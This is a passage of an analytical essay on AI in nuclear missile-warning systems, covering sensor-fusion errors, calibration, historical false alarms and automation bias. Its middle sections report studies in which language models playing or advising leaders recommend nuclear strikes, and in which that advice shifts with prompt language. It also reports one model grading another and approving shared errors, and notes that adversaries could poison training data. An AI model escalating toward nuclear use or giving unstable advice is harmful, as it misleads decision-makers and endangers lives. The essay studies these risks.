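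The president gains these minutes only if nobody else uses them. Commanders who receive a faster assessment may expect a faster decision. Hays warns that faster sensing and assessment could put pressure on the deliberation that allied consultation bodies exist to protect. AI Frontiers adds that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which it describes as AI-enabled, could cut decision time to less than ten minutes by avoiding detection until they are close. That estimate seems to apply mainly to ground radars. An infrared satellite could still detect the rocket that launched the weapon, but radar confirmation would come later.

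### Attacks that nobody has recorded

AI Frontiers points out that there are no training data for fighting a nuclear war. Its argument is about AI that makes nuclear decisions, but warning software has a similar problem. Engineers have plenty of sensor recordings from test flights, space launches and regional wars, but none from a large nuclear attack. They must simulate one, and the simulation will reflect their own ideas about how an enemy would attack.

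The software might then label a real attack as noise because the missiles came by a route that the simulations left out, or label a harmless event, such as the launch of a new type of scientific rocket on an unusual path, as an attack. People make the second mistake too, as Russian radar operators did with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. But an officer can say that an event looks strange, while a classifier with only two labels must assign one of them. Engineers can add a third label for unfamiliar events, but they then have to decide how unfamiliar an event must be to receive it, again without examples of real attacks.

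Engineers could train the software on more ordinary missile launches, which recent regional wars have supplied in large numbers. This data should improve the detection of single launches. It may help less with the most important cases, such as an attack with hundreds of intercontinental missiles, or with a few missiles launched after an enemy has damaged the sensors.

War would also change many of the inputs at once. Debris, interference and damaged equipment might all be far more common than in the training data, so peacetime tests could greatly underestimate the error rate. An opponent also has an incentive to cause more errors. Hays warns that adversaries could corrupt training data or the data that allies share, and AI Frontiers says AI has long had difficulty resisting such manipulation. Operators might receive the wrong label even when the data looks normal to them.

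Hand-written rules can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, but engineers can often find the rule responsible and correct it. With a large machine-learning classifier, they may have to retrain it and repeat all the tests, because retraining may also change its answers to other inputs.

### How fusion can hide a missing radar

Fusion software combines reports from several sensors into one estimate. If the sensors' errors are independent, it should multiply the odds of an attack by each sensor's likelihood ratio. A radar that is out of service provides no reading, so its ratio should be 1 (unless the outage itself is evidence of an attack). Two programming choices could make the result badly wrong. The software might use a satellite's data to estimate what the radar would have shown and then treat that estimate as a second observation, which would count the satellite's alert twice. Or it might treat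 the radar's last picture, which showed an empty sky, as current.

With the same error rates as before, a single satellite alert could lead to any of these results:

| How the software treats the missing radar | Probability of attack in calm times | Probability of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 1% | 50% |
| Fills the gap with an estimate based on the satellite's alert | 91% | 99.9% |
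| Reuses an old radar picture that showed nothing | 0.01% | 1% |

The evidence is identical in every row. In a crisis, the officer could see near certainty of an attack or of a false alarm when the correct answer is that nobody can tell. An officer who sees only the final percentage has no way to notice the mistake.

Real software would probably make less extreme errors. It might give an estimated radar track less weight than a real one, or stop using an old picture after a few seconds. But many modern fusion systems combine the raw data inside one large network, so engineers have no separate radar ratio to set to 1. They can instead train the network on examples with one sensor removed, so that it learns to give less confident answers. This works best for the kinds of gaps included in training, so a system trained with a radar switched off may still do badly with a radar that works in only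 half its directions.

Testers can check for this weakness fairly easily by removing each sensor in turn, feeding the system old data from another, and comparing its stated confidence with its actual error rate. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published such a test of its warning software, so outsiders do not know how large the error is or whether engineers have fixed it.

### When 99.9 per cent means 1 per cent

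A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often events occur. For example, about 90 per cent of the events it rates as 90 per cent likely to be attacks should turn out to be attacks. A model that is well calibrated during development can be badly calibrated in service, because attacks are far more common in its training data than in the world.

Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. The odds of an attack in the training data are 1 to 1. A satellite alert with a likelihood ratio of 990 raises them to 990 to 1, so the classifier correctly reports 99.9 per cent. To use that answer in the real world, someone has to adjust it:

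real odds = reported odds × (odds of attack in the world ÷ odds of attack in the training data)

In calm times, when the odds of an attack are 1 to 100,000 before any report, the classifier's 99.9 per cent becomes about 1 per cent. In the crisis example it becomes about 50 per cent. The classifier read the sensor correctly, but its 99.9 per cent applies to a set of examples in which half the events were attacks.

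Engineers know this correction well, but it requires the odds of an attack at that moment, which nobody can measure and which political leaders may judge very differently from engineers. The software could instead report the likelihood ratio of 990, and commanders could combine it with their own estimate of how likely an attack was before the sensor evidence came in. That would separate the sensor evidence from the political judgement, though an officer with a few minutes to decide might find a ratio harder to use than a percentage.

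The ratio could also be wrong, since it depends on error rates that may change in wartime. Even a carefully calibrated model would rely partly on simulation, because staff can check its claimed false-alert rate against years of harmless events but cannot check its detection rate against real attacks.

### Models that make the same mistakes

One possible safeguard is to have a second model check the first. This helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, as it did with the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used the results of two public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice questions:

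| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, 97.5 per cent of the pairs agreed more often than random guessing would predict, and on Hugging Face every pair did. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

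More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A main model and a backup may therefore be less independent if they are the two best models than if they are two weaker ones. The two best may still be the better choice, since they make fewer errors.

The random baseline probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. It assumes that every wrong answer is equally tempting, but exam writers often include one that looks right, and two people who had never met might both choose it. Knight and Leveson offered a similar explanation for their programmers' shared mistakes. For someone relying on a backup, though, a shared error is equally harmful whether it came from a common design or a difficult question.

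A more important limit is that the 60 per cent figure has no direct counterpart when the question is whether an attack is under way. Two models that can answer only yes or no must agree whenever both are wrong. The more useful measure here is how often both models are wrong about the same event, which cannot be calculated from their separate error rates alone. The agreement figures are more relevant to questions with many possible answers, such as what type of missile a sensor has detected.

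Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade another. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. It often overrated models from its own company even more. If a military used one language model to approve another's intelligence summaries, the first could approve errors that both models make, and the approval rate would make the summaries look more reliable than they were.

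The study did not include classifiers that read radar or infrared data, which may share more or fewer errors than language models do. A designer could reduce the risk by giving the models different evidence. If one model receives only infrared data and the other only radar data, each can check the other, much as the sensors do. Two models that read the same fused picture would both inherit any mistake in it, however different their designs.

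### Language models as simulated leaders

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early wargame in which all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old.

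In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

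Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, the result that drew most attention. Payne gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. Both figures are percentages of games, not decisions, although AI Frontiers, which is critical of such studies, says in almost these words that models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The two players together made an average of about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 96 per cent of games would include it at least once.

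The actual decisions were not independent, but the rate per decision seems to have been low. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Payne's charts show that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* also says that full-scale nuclear war was rare.

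All-out war occurred in three games, and a model deliberately chose it in only one of them. The other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Accidents never made an action milder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule escalated both to all-out war.

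The scoring also favoured escalation, an objection that *AI goes nuclear* (2026) attributes to Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. But the rules do not fully explain the results, because models behaved very differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

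No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made surrender harder for the models to choose than escalation. A simpler explanation is that the game gave them little reason to concede, since one side's loss was always the other's gain. The study had no human players, so it cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

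A simulated leader also does a different job from a warning system. After each turn, the players learned exactly what their opponent had done, though not whether it was an accident. They never had to work out whether an attack was under way, so the games are not evidence about false alarms. AI Frontiers adds that no political leader would hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons or blindly follow a machine's advice about it. The study is more relevant to the kind of decision-support software Hays describes, which would simulate an enemy's reactions and suggest options to a human.

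For that use, the most important finding is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Someone who tested it only in games without deadlines would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

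The deadline was a final turn, after which a losing side could no longer recover. It did not limit how long the models could think, so this result is not evidence about short decision times. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two, and that 21 games are too few to be confident about every result.

### Tests that ask the same thing twice

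Two later studies examined how far such advice depends on details that should not matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in an invented conflict. Each model advised the only nuclear-armed side, which could launch without risk of retaliation and would win if it did. Touchent varied how badly that side needed to launch and wrote the prompt in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination.

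In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side would otherwise lose, and never when its side was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs even when it was already winning, but in no Japanese runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, leaving the military situation unchanged. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40 to 93 per cent. When Touchent kept the same English prompt but told Sonnet to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. The scenario was extreme, however, and Touchent presented it as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The launch rates are therefore poor predictions of what the models would advise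 in a real crisis, but better evidence that a minor instruction can change the advice.

Jensen and colleagues used more realistic questions. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which real country the model was advising and how the prompt described the danger. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all.

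In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and most of these choices were threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent, but also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9 per cent. A single aggressiveness score would not show this. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a bias in the training data or a reasonable view of North Korea's position, and the study's results do not show which.

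When researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. They had shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows some randomness, so some disagreement was expected. Some of it may even be appropriate, because the questions had no correct answer and two options could be almost equally good. But an official who asked once would see one clear recommendation with a short rationale, and would not know that asking again might produce a different one. Running the question several times and showing the spread of answers would be an easy improvement.

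The LessWrong critique suggests that AI might one day serve as a check on human escalation, with the power to object to a nuclear strike but never to start one. This would avoid the worst outcome in the simulations, and a model that objected to a launch ordered on a false warning could be extremely valuable. But the safeguard would be unreliable if the same instability made its objections depend on the order of the options or the language of the prompt. A model with the power to block an order would also conflict with the requirement that the president's orders always get through. A model that could only advise would avoid that conflict, but someone would need time to read its objection and decide whether to believe it.

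## What human checking can catch in a few minutes

Anyone who checks a missile warning needs a reason to doubt it and enough time to investigate. In each of five well-known false warnings, somebody had both. The reasons varied widely, and planners had provided only some of them.

| False warning | What failed | What exposed the error | How long it took | Another safeguard still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
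| Moorestown radar, 28 October 1962 | Operators mistook a simulated launch for a real one | No explosion at the predicted time | Minutes, ending after the predicted impact | None that could settle the matter before impact |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack reached the live displays | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | First doubts in 1 minute, official verdict in less than 6 | Direct links from sensors to other command posts |
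| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into outgoing messages | Sensors showed nothing, and the counts made no sense | A few minutes | The same direct links, and telephone calls between posts |
| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | A computer classified sunlight as missile launches | Too few missiles for a real attack, and no radar data | About 2 minutes, by the duty officer's account | Ground radars and at least three higher levels of command |
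| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | Notice of the launch did not reach Russian radar crews | Further tracking showed the rocket was not heading for Russia | About 5 minutes, by the usual account | Consultation among senior leaders |

### A test tape during the Cuban crisis

On the morning of 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. They were running a tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the satellite with the simulated missile. In the Canadian Pugwash Group's account, overlapping radars that could have revealed the mistake were not operating. The unit that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites had taken on other work because of the crisis.

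The alarm ended when 9.02 passed with no report of an explosion. Waiting can show whether a report of one missile is true, but it does not help a commander who intends to launch before the warheads arrive.

### The simulated attack and the faulty chip

In November 1979 another simulation reached a live display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. NORAD's computers showed a mass missile attack and, as designed, automatically passed the warning to other command centres. The simulation was made to resemble an attack, and NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false.

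The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have tracked them were working and detected none, and working satellites detected no launches. SAC headquarters and the Pentagon received some sensor data that didn't pass through NORAD's computers, so officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. According to Brown, it took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false.

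Other sources disagree with parts of this account. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown is probably more reliable on this point, because he was reporting secretly to the president less than two weeks after the event. But his six minutes is hard to reconcile with a heading on a National Security Archive collection, according to which NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway".

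The cause is also less clear than the popular story suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a similar version a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the output somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. His officers had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but were turned down for lack of money.

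The fault of June 1980 came later in the chain, after NORAD's computers had analysed the data correctly. Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message formatted like a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

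At about 2.26 in the morning, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had seen nothing because they had no display of what their own equipment was sending out. SAC's bomber crews started their engines anyway. This first step was close to automatic, and human judgement decided what happened after it. According to a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, apparently by Brown, bombers on the ground had to go to a higher alert on any missile warning, however unlikely, so that they could escape in time.

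Hart and Goldwater found that officers soon dismissed the warning because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence that an attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different things.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference procedure included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft left the ground after officers established that the warning was false, and according to the National Security Archive it stayed up for several hours.

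Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines again. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, so the official explanation that the chip was at fault is not fully proven.

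These checks took a few minutes, which would be too long in some cases. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how William Odom, a White House military aide, heard of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". A six-minute check like Brown's could have finished after the missile landed.

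### What Stanislav Petrov did

In September 1983, the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning was false, and he is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig disputes this in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Podvig accepts Petrov's account of the night and thinks he made a good decision under stress, but disagrees with the popular account about what would have happened if Petrov had made the wrong one.

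According to Podvig, the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. Petrov could only add his opinion that it was wrong, which he did by telephone. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. Some accounts, including *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), say instead that Petrov decided not to report the warning.

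Podvig's more important argument is that the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, rather than to launch on warning as the popular story assumes. During the 1980s it was adding the ability to launch while an attack was still in progress. Under either plan, it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory. If everyone had believed the satellites, the most drastic result would have been a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but did not launch anything.

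*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that the satellites were still on trial and not yet connected to the system for controlling nuclear forces. The duty officer had to report an alarm, and a main centre then compared it with readings from other sensors. The article is openly hostile to Petrov and relies heavily on letters from Lata. But if Lata is right about the trial, Petrov's superiors had another reason to be sceptical.

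Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders who were told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to respond would have decided to retaliate. Podvig, whose evidence concerns the procedures, has the better case about how the system was supposed to work, but Blair was judging what frightened people might do despite those procedures. Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the alarm.

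If Podvig is right, the strongest safeguard in 1983 was the plan to wait for explosions, because it meant a mistaken assessment could not by itself lead to a launch. A false preliminary command could still have been dangerous, since American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces getting ready without knowing why.

### The notice that did not arrive

Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack in January 1995 because Norway's advance notice of the launch never reached them, though another part of their government apparently had it. The alarm reportedly reached President Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear launch. After about five minutes, tracking showed that the rocket would come down outside Russia.

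### Good design or good luck

Official inquiries into the American alarms mostly concluded that the safeguards had worked. Brown told Carter that the system corrected errors before they cascaded dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the machines' information to be false. They added that there were "many more steps" between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack.

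The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was less reassured. Its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, concluded that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony four years later, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither statement directly contradicts the senators, because a crisis or an unnecessary take-off is still far short of a nuclear launch.

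Scott Sagan objected that officials could have reacted more strongly to a false alarm if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult, but there was no confrontation like the one over Cuba.

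Asking whether anyone had planned for the clue that exposed each error can separate the two explanations. Engineers had deliberately sent some sensor data straight to several command posts, which exposed the false attack of 1979. The Soviet Union had deliberately put several levels of command above Petrov. But the faulty chip produced nonsense by chance. If it had sent the same plausible number to every post, officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt. At Moorestown, the crisis had removed a check that would normally have been available.

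The historical record is good evidence that layered checks can work, but luck seems to have made the false warnings easier to catch. Sensors were available to contradict the warnings of 1979 and 1980, and the false attack in June 1980 was unconvincing. The safeguards might well have caught a false warning that was harder to detect, but these incidents are not evidence that they would have.

The inquiries also covered mainly American safeguards. Soviet officers might have detected the American bombers preparing and raised their own alert. When reporters asked in 1980 whether such a chain reaction was possible, an American defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure.

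### What a record without accidental war can prove

In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. About 66 years have passed since then without an accidental nuclear war. If the chance of one is p in each year, and the years are independent, the probability of getting through n years is:

P(no accidental war) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 66 years, this gives:

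| Chance of accidental war each year | Probability of 66 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 4.4% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The record makes a risk of 10 per cent a year very hard to believe, but it does little to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking those two figures equally likely would now be only about 65 per cent confident in the lower one. But over the next 66 years, an annual risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 6 per cent, and one of 1 per cent to about 48 per cent.

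Counting false warnings instead of years does not help much. Human checks that missed one serious false warning in three would still catch five in a row about 13 per cent of the time. The five cases are also not a random sample. They are famous partly because people caught them.

The calculation also treats the risk as the same every year. It was probably much higher during the Cuban crisis than in most other years. Sensors, procedures and relations between states have all changed since then, so a good record under the old arrangements is weaker evidence about new ones. A large nuclear war might also have left few people to study the record, and philosophers disagree about how much that should reduce confidence in a history of survival.

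### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The opposite mistake, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject output that one should have believed. An officer prone to automation bias might confirm a false warning, while one who distrusted the system too much might dismiss a real attack.

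Petrov had some reason to defer to the computer. According to Podvig, the satellites' designers were especially proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the data. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position may simply trust the machine.

Frequent false alarms push people the other way, toward dismissing warnings. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, plus 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. None of those threats was an attack, so an officer who called all 147 false without looking at the evidence would have been right every time. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency" about handling false alerts.

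The historical record therefore shows only that officers have rejected false warnings. Nobody knows how reliably they would recognise a real attack. In June 1980, confusion continued after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

Exercises can test whether officers recognise an attack, though simulated attacks caused the false alarms of 1962 and 1979. In September 1980, NORAD opened a separate site for testing software. GAO later testified that fixing the chip and the testing arrangements cost more than $16 million.

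More accurate warning software might leave officers less prepared to catch its mistakes. A classifier that removed 90% of false alerts would give officers only a tenth as much practice in rejecting them.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this kind of trust in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also measured how much each person knew about AI and compared that with their willingness to follow the advice.

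People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected their choices.

This might mean that a short introduction to AI makes officers more prone to automation bias than no training at all. But Horowitz and Kahn measured existing knowledge and did not assign people to training, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, for whom a mistake had no serious consequences. Trained crews might do better because they know the equipment, or worse because they are frightened and short of time.

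Some war games include officers and officials. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2023 series of games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in which some teams could interfere with an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of these teams launched a nuclear attack. The games show how some experienced people might use such an advantage in a tense crisis, but they did not test whether a watch crew would catch a false warning.

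### When every display depends on the same software

Keeping a "human in the loop" means a machine cannot act until a person approves. This lets the person refuse and makes someone responsible for the decision, but it does not give the person any evidence the machine lacks.

The officers of June 1980 had such evidence. Some of it would disappear if every command post relied on one program that combined all the sensor data into a single picture:

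| Reason for doubt in June 1980 | Was it available in November 1979? | Would it remain with one shared picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors had detected no missiles | Yes | Only if officers could still see the separate sensor data |
| The warning followed no logical pattern | Not at first, because the simulation was realistic | Perhaps not, because the software would try to produce a consistent track |
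| Command posts saw different things | Apparently not, because the attack appeared on their screens at the same time | No |

The direct sensor links are the most valuable of these, since they exposed both errors, but even in 1980 they did not cover every sensor. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent data to all four main command posts. The other sensors, including the radars expected to track land-based Soviet missiles first, reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results. If NORAD had processed those radar reports wrongly, the other posts could have checked the result against the satellite data but not against the original radar data.

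An officer who only rereads the same output adds no evidence, so the officer's agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Having a second and third officer read it would not help either, although the record would then show that three people had approved the warning.

People can still contribute knowledge from outside the system. They can telephone a radar site, ask whether anyone has announced a rocket launch, or consider whether an enemy would really begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. Petrov reportedly reasoned in 1983 that an enemy would not. That was a good argument at the time, but an attacker could start with a few missiles aimed at sensors or command posts, and an officer who relied on Petrov's reasoning would dismiss a genuine warning.

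Political judgement has a similar weakness. It helps people reject false warnings in calm times but may lead them to accept one in a crisis. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal and Cournoyer, 2022) lists intuition and bias among the influences on nuclear decisions. An officer with two minutes may not be able to tell whether they are relying on intuition or bias.

The outside knowledge may itself depend on software. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. A warning officer who consulted such a program for context would have seen the government's own suspicions presented as new evidence.

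A person's veto is most useful when they have a separate source of information and time to consult it. Without these, the person can still refuse on principle or follow a rule against launching on warning alone. Such a rule can prevent a disaster even when the person cannot tell whether the display is correct.

### Taking the human stage away

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation in the 1980s with a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it found them and could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. They could send up command rockets to transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

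Perimeter therefore kept a human step but assigned it to a few junior people. Because it required signs of explosions, it avoided the kind of mistake that sunlight caused in 1983. It may also have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, since leaders who expected retaliation to follow their deaths had less need to act on a doubtful report. But the officers in the bunker would have been cut off from their superiors and dependent almost entirely on the system for information. Blair was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

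Schwartz and Horowitz tested a more aggressive use of automation. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. The warning was either vague or an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would control the response. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The idea was that a threat might be more believable if nobody could back out of it.

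In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament answered as follows:

| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Nuclear threat under human control | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

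The MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Russia's line when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. But they did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, or an accident significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

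Members of the public reacted more strongly. In the first study, of 800 people, automation raised the estimated chance of deliberate nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and of accidental use by about 13. A second study, of about 1,060 people, dropped the description of the computer as making the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

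In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". The claim about credibility fits the responses from the public samples better than those from the MPs, who are closer to real decisions. All the responses were about an imaginary crisis, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do. But they do give a state some reason to think automation could be useful for coercion.

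In the experiment, Russia would obtain that advantage by letting its warning sensors trigger a launch directly. A false detection like the one in 1983 could then start a nuclear attack. No officer like Petrov would telephone his superiors, the General Staff would not compare the satellite data with the radar data, and the system would not have to wait for an explosion before launching.

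## All three faults in one chain

A missing sensor, unreliable software and hurried officers can all affect the same warning. A small model shows how much more dangerous they are together than apart. All its numbers are invented to show the structure.

Suppose that each year brings one serious false alert. It reaches national leaders as a report of attack only if all of the following happen:

1. The warning software passes the alert instead of filtering it out (probability 0.05).
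2. A second sensor fails to refute it (0.01).
3. The officers on duty accept it (0.05).

Each probability applies to alerts that have already got past the earlier stages, so multiplying them gives the yearly rate of false attack reports:

1 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000025

That is about one false report in 40,000 years. The model leaves out how a leader would respond to a false report, so this figure is not a launch rate.

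Now suppose a radar is out of service. The chance that no second sensor refutes the alert rises to 0.3, staying below 1 because other sensors cover part of the same area. The software's figure might rise to 0.15 if it receives data unlike anything in its training, and the officers' figure might rise to 0.2 if they are tired.

| Condition | Software passes | Second sensor fails to refute | Officers accept | False reports per year | About once in |
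|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.000025 | 40,000 years |
| Sensor impaired | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.00075 | 1,300 years |
| Software impaired | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.000075 | 13,000 years |
| Officers impaired | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| All three, none affecting another | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 110 years |
| All three, with the faults worsening one another | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 17 years |

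### What each step adds

If three teams each studied a different fault, they would find increases of 0.000725, 0.00005 and 0.000075 false reports a year. Adding these to the original rate gives about 0.0009. The rate with all three faults is 0.009, ten times as high.

The sum is too low because each team measured its fault in an otherwise healthy chain. The software fault lets through three times as many false alerts, but this has little effect while a second sensor rules out 99 per cent of them. With the radar out, the second stage rules out only 70 per cent, and the same software fault adds 30 times as many false reports as it does when the radar is working.

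The teams could correct this error without a joint test by reporting ratios instead of increases. The sensor fault multiplies the rate by 30, the software fault by 3 and the officers' fault by 4. The combined factor is 360, and 360 times 0.000025 is 0.009. The tenfold gap therefore comes largely from how the teams report their results.

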